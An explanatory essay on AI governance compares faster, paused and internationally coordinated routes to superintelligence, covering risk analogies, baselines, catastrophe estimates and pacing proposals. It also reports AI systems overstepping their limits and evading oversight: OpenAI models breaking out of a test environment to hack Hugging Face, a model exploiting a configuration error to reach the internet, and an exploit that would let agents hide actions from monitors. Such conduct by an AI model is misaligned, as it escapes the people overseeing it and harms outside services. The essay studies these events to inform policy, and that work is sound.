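# Comparing alternative routes to advanced AI with the current development path

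## The decision as a choice between risky paths

Comparing alternative routes to advanced AI with the current development path is a problem in AI governance and ethics. A few competing companies are now developing increasingly capable general AI, with mostly voluntary limits on how fast they go. People who think this is dangerous have proposed slowing down, stopping temporarily or permanently, building a different kind of system, or giving the work to different builders. Critics respond that these alternatives have their own dangers and drawbacks. The problem is deciding which route offers the best balance of dangers and benefits.

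*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), argues that no safe alternative to developing advanced AI exists and that the choice is "between different risky trajectories". Public debate usually leaves out this comparison. Someone puts the chance that advanced AI kills everyone at, say, one in ten and asks whether any responsible society would accept that, and most listeners assume that the alternative is safe. Suppose, as an invented example, that building AI quickly carries a 10 percent chance of ruin. That would be a very bad choice for a society that otherwise faced no such risk. But if the same society faced a 15 percent chance of ruin from war and engineered disease, and AI would remove that danger, building AI would be the smaller risk. If a slower way of building it brought the total risk down to 5 percent, the slower way would be better still. Comparing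 paths therefore does not favour speed in itself, and it is an equally strong objection to listing the benefits of AI as though only the current path could deliver them.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. The interviewer in a World Economic Forum podcast described it as AI that is as intelligent as humans, which is close to how most people use the term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on where the line between them falls. That is reasonable for comparing routes, but the line would matter if a government prohibited crossing it.

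Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue other goals, and people might be unable to stop it. Under this definition, a system that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned, because the intended goals don't have to be good.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential for a good future. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and LessWrong's entry *Existential risk* quotes his original definition, an outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A catastrophe in this sense need not kill anyone, since a peaceful world that permanently limited itself to a small part of what it could have achieved would qualify. A plague that killed 99 percent of people would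 not by itself be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Goff (2025) lists the four classes that Bostrom later distinguished: extinction, permanent stagnation far below the technological limit, a mature civilisation with an irredeemable flaw, and ruin that comes after a promising start. Whether a very slow route could itself be a catastrophe depends on this wider meaning.

The wider meaning is also imprecise. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear and asks, among other things, whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). Suppose a government bans advanced AI, and later generations could lift the ban but almost certainly will not. Humanity's potential is intact, but the expected value of its future may have dropped a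 great deal. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened, because they define it differently.

### Russian roulette and risky surgery

Two analogies have shaped the argument, and each contains an assumption about what happens to someone who declines the gamble.

Tam Hunt, a lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argue in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) that to control a superintelligence, people would have to explain its choices, predict them, and verify the explanations and predictions. In their view, explanation fails because today's systems are black boxes, and prediction fails because anyone who could foresee how a superintelligence will reach its goals would have to be as intelligent as it is. They conclude that the control problem has no solution and that building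 superintelligence means playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber", and they add that there is no hurry to build it.

A player who puts the revolver down loses nothing and misses nothing worth having. Anyone who uses the Russian roulette image assumes the same is true of humanity. The image also suggests that the odds stay the same however long the player waits, whereas research might improve them. Hunt and Yampolskiy would deny this, given what they believe about control. But their premise supports more than the pause they ask for. If nobody can control a superintelligence even in principle, no length of pause makes it safe to build one, and they should conclude that it should never be built.

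Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the same image for a different complaint. *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*, a 2024 report by the UN telecommunications agency ITU, records his objection to private entities playing roulette "with the entire human race for private gain". In February 2026 he told the news agency AFP that governments which allow this commit "a total dereliction of duty", as Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*. Russell objects to who takes the risk and who is exposed to it. He accepts that AI could bring benefits, and in his 2023 *Written Statement* to a United States Senate forum he says he is motivated by its potential to amplify the benefits of civilisation. Bostrom cites Russell among the writers whose roulette analogy he rejects, but proof that the benefits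 are large would not answer this objection.

Bostrom compares the decision to that of a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising risk of death each day. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient can expect many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on factors such as the patient's tolerance for risk, the quality of life after a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Bostrom thinks each of these has a clear parallel in the decision about superintelligence, which could cure disease and reverse ageing. He calculates that people now alive should often accept quite high risks to get it.

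The surgery analogy works if the patient is each existing person, but it is doubtful if the patient is humankind with all its possible descendants. A patient who declines surgery will die anyway, and so will every living person. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die each day. Humanity is not obviously in the same position, because new people are born and the species is not in its last months. Bostrom does hold that existential risk from other technologies looks set to increase, but that is far from a condition that is fatal if untreated. He is open about having chosen existing people, and in a preface to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that an overall verdict would have to include other important factors.

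Surgery also requires the patient's consent, even when the operation is in the patient's interest. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that a majority would agree. In his view, the average person would think it mad to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom has answered critics of this sort by saying that an analysis of the tradeoffs can inform the choice, whoever makes it. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result without consent.

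In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers pointed out further gaps in the surgery analogy. One noted that death is not the worst outcome, because people who align a superintelligence to themselves could hold everyone else in permanent servitude. Others asked about alternatives, such as longevity medicine that does not depend on superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress there would make a longer wait worthwhile for existing people, though he thinks it has been slow so far. The analogy also hides a difference of scale. A failed superintelligence could kill everyone at once, and there are no earlier attempts to learn from, whereas when a patient dies in surgery, other people survive and surgeons learn something for the next operation.

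Finally, both images involve a single moment of decision, a trigger pull or a first incision. Bostrom notes that superintelligence may arrive through many small advances and deployments, with no launch date. In that case there will be many chances to change course, and perhaps none will seem important at the time.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks, which makes the disagreement easier to state. A state risk grows with the time spent in a given condition. A family living on a flood plain faces one, because the longer they stay, the more likely they are to be flooded at some point. A step risk comes from making a transition, however long it takes. Someone who jumps a ditch may break an ankle, and waiting an hour first doesn't add to that danger. It may reduce the danger if they spend the hour looking for a plank.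 Some writers prefer the term "transition risk" to "step risk", and Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* that the philosopher Toby Ord uses it.

The heart patient faces both kinds of risk, since the disease is a state risk and the operation is a step risk, whereas roulette involves only a step risk. Much of the disagreement over the two analogies is therefore about how large the state risk is, which depends on whose deaths count. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI, and this was a large part of why he did not welcome faster progress in computer hardware. His 2026 surgery analogy reverses that judgement less than it seems to, because the earlier judgement concerned threats to humanity's future, while the later paper counts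 the ordinary deaths of people now alive. The guide also lists, among the 2014 book's points, that concern for present people favours speed.

Waiting is worthwhile when it lowers the step risk by more than the state risk that builds up in the meantime. But the state itself changes as AI advances. Bostrom warns that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by raising the stakes of rivalry between great powers. If so, pausing at that point would leave people waiting in a more dangerous world than pausing several years earlier, whatever safety researchers achieved during the pause.

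### How routes differ, and what a comparison must estimate

Routes to advanced AI differ in pace, in the kind of system built, and in who builds it. These differences are easily grouped under one term. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) counts as "slowing down" a general drop in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to particular categories of system until there is strong confidence that they are safe. A general drop in speed changes the pace but not the kind of system built. A shift of effort changes what people build, even if the field as a whole moves as fast as before. A halt to particular categories affects both, and Grace allows that it could be permanent for systems that are inherently unsafe.

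Changes in who builds advanced AI are often a side effect of policies meant to change the pace of development. Grace reports the worry that campaigns for restraint would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, leaving the lead to others. Bostrom argues similarly that a pause with an exemption for national security could push the work out of civilian firms and into the military. Forgoing advanced AI altogether is also one of the routes, and it needs the same scrutiny.

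Two people who agree on how likely AI is to end in disaster can still disagree about what to do, because that probability is only part of what they need. Any comparison has to estimate five things:

- The risk on each path, including the path that looks like doing nothing. This covers misuse, war and tyranny as well as misaligned AI.
- The benefits that each path gives up or postpones, and who loses them. A delay of twenty years means one thing to a child of ten and another to someone of eighty.
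- How the risk changes with time. Research may make the step safer, while the spread of dangerous tools makes the wait more hazardous. For anyone who shares Hunt and Yampolskiy's view of control, the step never becomes safe.
- Whether anyone can follow the path in practice. Bostrom concedes that his models treat timing as a knob, and that nobody has full control of it. Russell believes that the head of every leading AI company wants to "disarm", as Bove reports, but that none can do so alone, since competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief.
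- What the path makes irreversible. Nobody can undo an extinction. Governments can in principle lift a moratorium, but Bostrom fears that one could harden into a permanent ban without anyone having decided that it should.

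## The current path and what would happen anyway

Judging an alternative route to advanced AI requires a forecast of where the current path would lead if nobody intervened. That forecast starts from the state of the industry at the end of 2026.

### Who is building, and how fast

Most of the leading developers are American. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, SSI and Thinking Machines. China is the main rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

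A common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model can complete about half the time. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, say it doubles roughly every seven months for software tasks, which is close to the average since 2019. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, found a doubling every 89 days since 2024. That is about seventeenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the slower rate. Other evidence on whether progress is speeding up conflicts. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend line, while the independent research group Epoch AI had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

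It is harder to say how much of AI research AI systems already do because, as Fist and colleagues point out, companies disclose most of the relevant information voluntarily or not at all. The work requires both software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. AI's progress in software engineering is well documented, but there is less evidence about its research taste. In one open-ended project on a problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days improved it by 23 percent. The gap is large, but it comes from a single project with only two human researchers, and Anthropic reported the result itself.

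AI does not yet do all the work of AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that AI still needs people's help to produce the next model, though perhaps not for much longer. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, highlights this passage. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, and a simple METR forecast predicts that more than 99 percent of the tasks will be automated by 2032. Full automation might only keep the present trend going, for example if data runs short. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies were worried enough to ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

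So far, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how fast to proceed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 it had put off pretraining its next model (the long first stage of training) until at least January. Smaller research projects continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and the company will wait longer if its security and alignment work is not good enough by then. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make the next one more capable. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days. Also on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative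 to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, but they also said it was imperative to continue building smarter AI. Bills before the US Congress, such as the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

### Three baselines

A baseline is what one expects to happen if the decision-maker in question does not intervene. People often confuse three different baselines.

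Nobody can choose to freeze the world with today's models, diseases and risk of war, although the Russian roulette image depends on that option. Even a pause would not do it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project considers a rule that companies must spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would stop them training new frontier models. It still expects people to keep finding more efficient ways to run the old ones.

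If nobody intervenes, the world is forecast to change quickly. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely on "a default path where we keep scaling AI without collectively agreeing to slow down". That path excludes a collective agreement, but a company could still slow down by itself. The assumption that nobody intervenes is also hard to sustain for long. The Institute for Progress expects the public to demand action if serious harm appears, which could lead to a crude measure such as a ban on AI data centres. A legislature that does nothing this year may therefore make a harsher law more likely later.

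The forecast if one actor abstains covers how the others would respond if a single company or country dropped out. They might take its customers and hire its staff, or they might slow down because they have less to copy. They might also treat its exit as a warning.

These baselines are easy to mix up, even within one sentence. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a decision not to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. Humanity goes without the benefits if nobody builds advanced AI, whereas authoritarian powers get it only if somebody does. Amodei's sentence is correct because it joins the two outcomes with "or", but anyone who attributes both to the same decision is using two baselines at once.

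### One company, one government, all governments

Suppose four companies in one country lead the field, and the board of the most careful one is deciding whether to stop. The figures below, which are invented, give the chance of catastrophe over the whole transition to superintelligence.

| Who decides | Risk if it does nothing new | What it could do | Risk if it does that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The careful company | 20% | Stop | 22% |
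| Its government | 20% | Slow all four companies, as far as their lead over foreign rivals allows | 14% |
| All governments together | 20% | Slow everyone for many years | 5% |

If the careful company stops, the other three carry on and the field loses its most cautious member, so the risk rises by two percentage points. The company's board should therefore continue development. The government faces the same industry and the same 20 percent risk, but it should slow development because it can slow all four companies at once. It cannot safely do this for long, because a foreign rival would take the lead after about a year. All governments together could maintain the slowdown for as long as the research required.

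A protester might compare the company's work with a world where AI development is frozen and the risk over the same period is perhaps 1 percent, and accuse the company of adding 19 percentage points. The board would reply that staying in the field lowers the risk by two points. In this example both calculations are correct. The protester's figure measures the risk the whole industry creates, which matters to a government, and the board's measures the difference one company makes.

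The board's answer also depends on the assumption that other companies and governments ignore the company's exit. Suppose instead that there is a chance, s, that a leading developer's decision to stop would prompt governments to begin the joint slowdown in the last row. The risk after stopping is then 22 − 17s percent, which falls below 20 percent once s exceeds 2/17, or about 12 percent. A board that thinks there is a one-in-eight chance of this should stop, even though stopping will most likely raise the risk slightly.

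Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project to Amodei's November essay, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. If Lifland is right about how long it would take, any single government can reduce the risk only so far, however willing it is.

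### "Coming regardless"

Anthropic has long justified its existence by pointing to what would happen without it. In a statement quoted by Lawfare, the company says that if "powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The board in the example reasons the same way, and for a single company the premise is close to true, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers would not close if Anthropic did.

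The premise that powerful AI will come anyway makes no sense for all governments together, because they would be deciding whether it comes. A national government falls between a single company and all governments. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", a passage Lifland quotes to disagree with it. One company plainly cannot pause the field, but the AI Futures Project thinks the US government could make American companies pace their work today with essentially no further preparation. The claim that a pause is infeasible therefore needs a separate argument about governments, beyond the limits on what one company can do.

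Saying that advanced AI will be built "regardless" also leaves open when it will be built. Rivals can learn from the leaders by training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which developers call distillation, and by stealing methods. The AI Futures Project argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would therefore slow down too. That would explain why a rival four to eight months behind might need a year to catch up with a leader that had halted. It is also uncertain whether China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it "does not yet appear bent on racing". They warn that the United States could provoke the race it fears, in which case the participants would be partly responsible for making their own premise true.

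The argument also depends on careful developers making the field safer by being in it. Anthropic offers some support for this. It can show that a cautious company makes money, and it has given up some speed for safety. Tech Trenches reports Amodei's statement that holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But a company with a lead of several months does more than fill a place that a less careful company would otherwise take. The Institute for Progress describes the release of Mythos as a significant jump in the cyber capabilities of frontier models. It also notes that Anthropic has reported security incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less involved. This doesn't prove that the field would be safer without Anthropic, but one company's care does not automatically outweigh the extra competition it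 brings.

Any company that thinks it is more careful than average can make the same argument, and most companies probably think so. They all then take part, and each cites the others as proof that AI was coming anyway. The argument doesn't settle how hard a company should push the frontier once it has joined, and it gives no reason to oppose a rule that would bind everyone. Amodei's request for legislation is consistent with it. A developer that opposed such a law because AI is "coming regardless" would be judging a government's decision by what would happen if a single company held back.

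### Estimates of catastrophe

Published figures for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe differ enormously. The forecasters do disagree, but they were also answering different questions.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI*. The median answer was 5 percent when they asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10 percent when they asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. Different groups answered the two questions, and the higher median for the narrower question suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The survey also predates the systems and incidents of 2026.

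In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records in prediction competitions, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The estimate excludes other kinds of disaster and anything after 2100.

The AI Futures Project offers its figure of 75 percent "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment will be. The figure is the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed period of 1.5 years, which begins with AI that fully automates coding and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the same example, strict limits on risk lower the chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Gan uses the 75 percent to calibrate a model and calls it the group's judgement. Readers who see it in a list of forecasts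 could easily mistake it for a firmer estimate.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are close to certain that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their claim is conditional, so someone who agreed with it but expected a worldwide ban could give a low overall probability of catastrophe.

Averaging these numbers would produce a meaningless result. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a full-speed takeoff at 20 percent, the risk of disaster in such a takeoff at 75 percent, and the risk on every other course at 5 percent. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.19, or 19 percent. She could sincerely answer "75 percent" to one interviewer and "19 percent" to another, but the average of the two, 47 percent, does not match anything she believes.

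A survey result can also mislead when used as a baseline, because a respondent who says 5 percent may be counting on governments to step in. If a government then takes 5 percent as a reason to stay out, it removes the intervention that kept the estimate low. The government needs an estimate of the risk if it stays out, which respondents weren't asked for. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, similarly rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. That seems right, although it doesn't make the risk small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

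### How the baseline moved in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, so it is no longer reasonable to picture the current path as a race in which nobody stops. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended some uses of its frontier models in its research clusters. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in deployment-focused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Its largest planned run of that kind stayed on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

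KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that a second pause followed within three months. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

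In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's postponement came at the end of November.

These events belong in the no-intervention forecast, because no government ordered them. Comparing a new law with an unrestrained race therefore counts existing restraint as a benefit of the law. For example, Amodei's proposed legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days would add only 46 to 76 days at Anthropic, which already waits 14, for as long as the company keeps its own rule. Similarly, if developers kept pausing after incidents during a takeoff, they would not be moving at the full speed that the 75 percent figure is based on, and the benefit of regulating them would be smaller than the drop from 75 to 40 percent.

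Not every announcement should be counted as a slowdown, either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. It accepts that something moved, because Anthropic's prospectus listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors before the company listed its shares on 19 November, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic also released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, so customers noticed no pause. The evidence that a pause hurt the company is a little better for OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Outsiders have checked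 only part of its security work. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and they have not verified OpenAI's fixes.

The pauses were also short, and OpenAI's two began after its models had gained access they should not have had. A dangerous model that behaved well in testing would not have triggered either. How much restraint to assume in the baseline therefore depends on whether future failures will be visible and whether companies will keep responding when they have more to lose by it. A law would add fewer days at Anthropic than it seems to, because Anthropic already has its 14-day rule. But Anthropic can drop that rule at any time, and a law would still apply if it did. A law would also bind the companies that have no such rule.

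## Routes that change the pace

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks or months, and the companies decided when to end them. Several proposals would keep the same technology but make the delay longer or firmer. They differ in how long the delay would last, who would enforce it, and what would end it.

### Requests for more time

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of frontier AI companies published in July 2026, asks for less than the other proposals in this section. According to the AI Futures Project, the signatories want the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require. Someone could sign without believing that development should slow this year, and inspectors would have nothing to check until those tools existed.

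In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a delay of one or two years. The three steps he proposed were outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. Embedded evaluators can see what a company is training and how it uses models internally, but they can slow development only if someone can act on what they find. In November, Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, which is closer to a rule. Even if companies did nothing useful during each wait, it would take about four to twelve waits to add up to one or two years.

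If the AI Futures Project is right that China could catch up within about a year of an American halt, the second of Amodei's two years would need China's cooperation.

### Four rules for American companies

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, a week after the letter, offers four possible rules. It calls them tentative, and less than a week of work went into them. The paper suggests that the government start with the simplest rule and move to better but more difficult ones as it gains experience.

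The simplest route is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use their computing power only to run existing models for outside customers, and leave the rest idle. An inspector would have to confirm that no chip was training a model or running research experiments. If penalties were harsh enough, interviews with employees and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient to confirm this. Companies could still generate a large stock of training data before the pause and use it afterwards. The pause is proposed as a stopgap until there are rules under which training can resume.

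A milder, longer-lasting rule would require companies to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the proposals, assumes that discoveries from the safety research would help capability as much as another 5 percent would. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo guesses that companies now use about half their computing power for research and training. On these figures, the rule would cut the effective share of computing power going to capability from about a half to a tenth.

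An inspector would have to check that the customers were real. A company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and then buy the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations, so the rule would forbid both. Safety research is harder to check because most projects improve safety and capability together, and the company understands them better than a regulator does. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results. A company that used this share to improve capability would then fund all of the work while its competitors benefited. But companies might keep their best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to real systems. The minimum share would start at 5 percent, small enough that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capability, and rise to 25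 percent if the arrangement worked.

Checking the ratio of training to customer use may be enough within one country. But *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post on verification between states, argues that this ratio reveals too little about a data centre's activity to rule out covert development. The AI Futures Project also expects an international version to need stronger checks, built into hardware.

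Instead of setting shares, the government could bar companies from using an AI in AI research until nine months after it finished training. This rule would slow research more as AI contributed more to it. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. It would also give the public access to new models before companies used them to build the next ones, and delay any opportunity for an AI to sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

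To enforce the lag, an inspector would have to judge whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with practice. A commenter on its post raised two difficulties. It is hard to say when training ends, and capabilities could build up for nine months without real-world feedback on whether the new models were aligned. The rule allows companies to release models during that time, so the second difficulty applies mainly to behaviour that appears only when AI does AI research.

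### The cap on assessed risk

The paper's preferred rule would limit danger directly. The government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each assessor would estimate the chance that a company's operations over some future period would cause an existential catastrophe, and the regulator would take a weighted average. If the average exceeded a limit, the company would have to change its operations. The assessors would also need to agree on when an AI takeover becomes irreversible. If they set the marker at a billion deaths, governments would probably have lost the power to intervene long before it was reached. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, would be more useful but harder to agree on.

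In the AI Futures Project's example, which also gives the 40 percent chance of takeover under strict limits, each of three companies is allowed to incur a risk of about 1 percent a month. If all three used their full allowance every month, the combined risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months and 60 percent after 30. A monthly cap therefore limits the total only if the dangerous period is short or the cap falls over time. Gan has tested caps of this kind in a formal model. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1 percent is enormous, but thinks that keeping the risk even that low could be very hard once AI is rapidly improving itself. For comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

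They prefer the cap for two reasons. A fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas they want the time later, when haste is more dangerous and AI can do more to help with safety research. The cap also rewards precautions other than slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, withdrawing the model would lower the company's assessed risk but wouldn't help it comply with a fixed-share rule. The cap would also give all the companies a reason to adopt a safer kind of AI, even if it were ten times less efficient, and would let a company with strong evidence of safety go faster.

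All of this depends on the assessors' judgement, which companies would try to influence. A government could also use it to punish a company it disliked or excuse one it favoured, and bias would be hard to prove. Officials could take bribes under the simpler rules too, but they would be easier to catch, because whether a company is training a forbidden model is a matter of fact. The paper adds that assessors could simply be wrong, that a cap on near-term risk might not encourage long-term safety research, and that it would be hard to include the danger of rivals stealing models. It also warns that a badly run cap could displace cruder rules that are harder to cheat.

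Assessors also need access that a company cannot withdraw. METR has employee-level access at Anthropic, but readers of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that this access is voluntary, and that a company could restrict it as soon as an audit threatened its training plans. One reader contrasted this with banking, where examiners have a legal right of access. A similar right seems sensible for AI assessors, and the rules on shares and on the nine-month lag would need it too.

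Another reader objected that no existing law lets the US government impose any of this. The Defense Production Act, for example, is meant to increase factory output, and a court might not let officials use it to restrict data centres. A new law, an agency and detailed regulations could take four to six years. The authors' median estimates for the full automation of software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, and they are confident that strict pacing should begin by that stage. Someone replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks, and that the government had already pressured AI companies this year without clear legal authority. A pause could plausibly happen this quickly in an emergency, but a risk cap needs trained assessors and tested methods. The authors disagree about whether strict pacing should begin now, but they all want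 to start testing moderate versions.

### AI 2040: Plan A

An international agreement could delay superintelligence for much longer than American rules could. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes one year by year. Without the agreement, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. With it, superintelligence arrives in 2040. The authors call this "Plan A" because they recommend it, and according to 80,000 Hours they think there is only a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it will happen. The main steps are as follows:

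1. In the late 2020s, a series of alarming events convinces the US president that the race is out of control, and the United States proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees because it has similar fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would help it.
2. Both countries declare where their AI chips are and stop training new models while they negotiate. This complete halt lasts about six months in 2029.
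3. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones to licensed data centres, which the other country can inspect.
4. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. They publish what happens in their training data centres, including their alignment methods. Customers' conversations remain private, and companies do not publish the trained models themselves.
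5. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the ceiling when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. Companies may still run more copies of it.
6. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them control over ultimate levers of power, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to run ordinary politics. The AIs then develop superintelligence.

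Verification begins with counting chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace most of the others through sales records. The plan estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

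Inspectors would then have to know what the chips were doing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a technical proposal on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests putting network taps on the data centre's cables. The taps record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through, so the operator cannot change its records later without creating a mismatch. To keep costs low, inspectors check only a random sample of the records. They do this in an isolated facility, for example by rerunning the computation. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and that verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. Alexander expects the technology to take another one or two years to develop.

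The agreement could also break down, and because countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, they could then race much faster than if they had never signed. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each country can destroy the other's new data centres. One method is to design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a code from the rival country. Another is to put the data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other country could seize them with less risk of a major war.

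### What the decade is for

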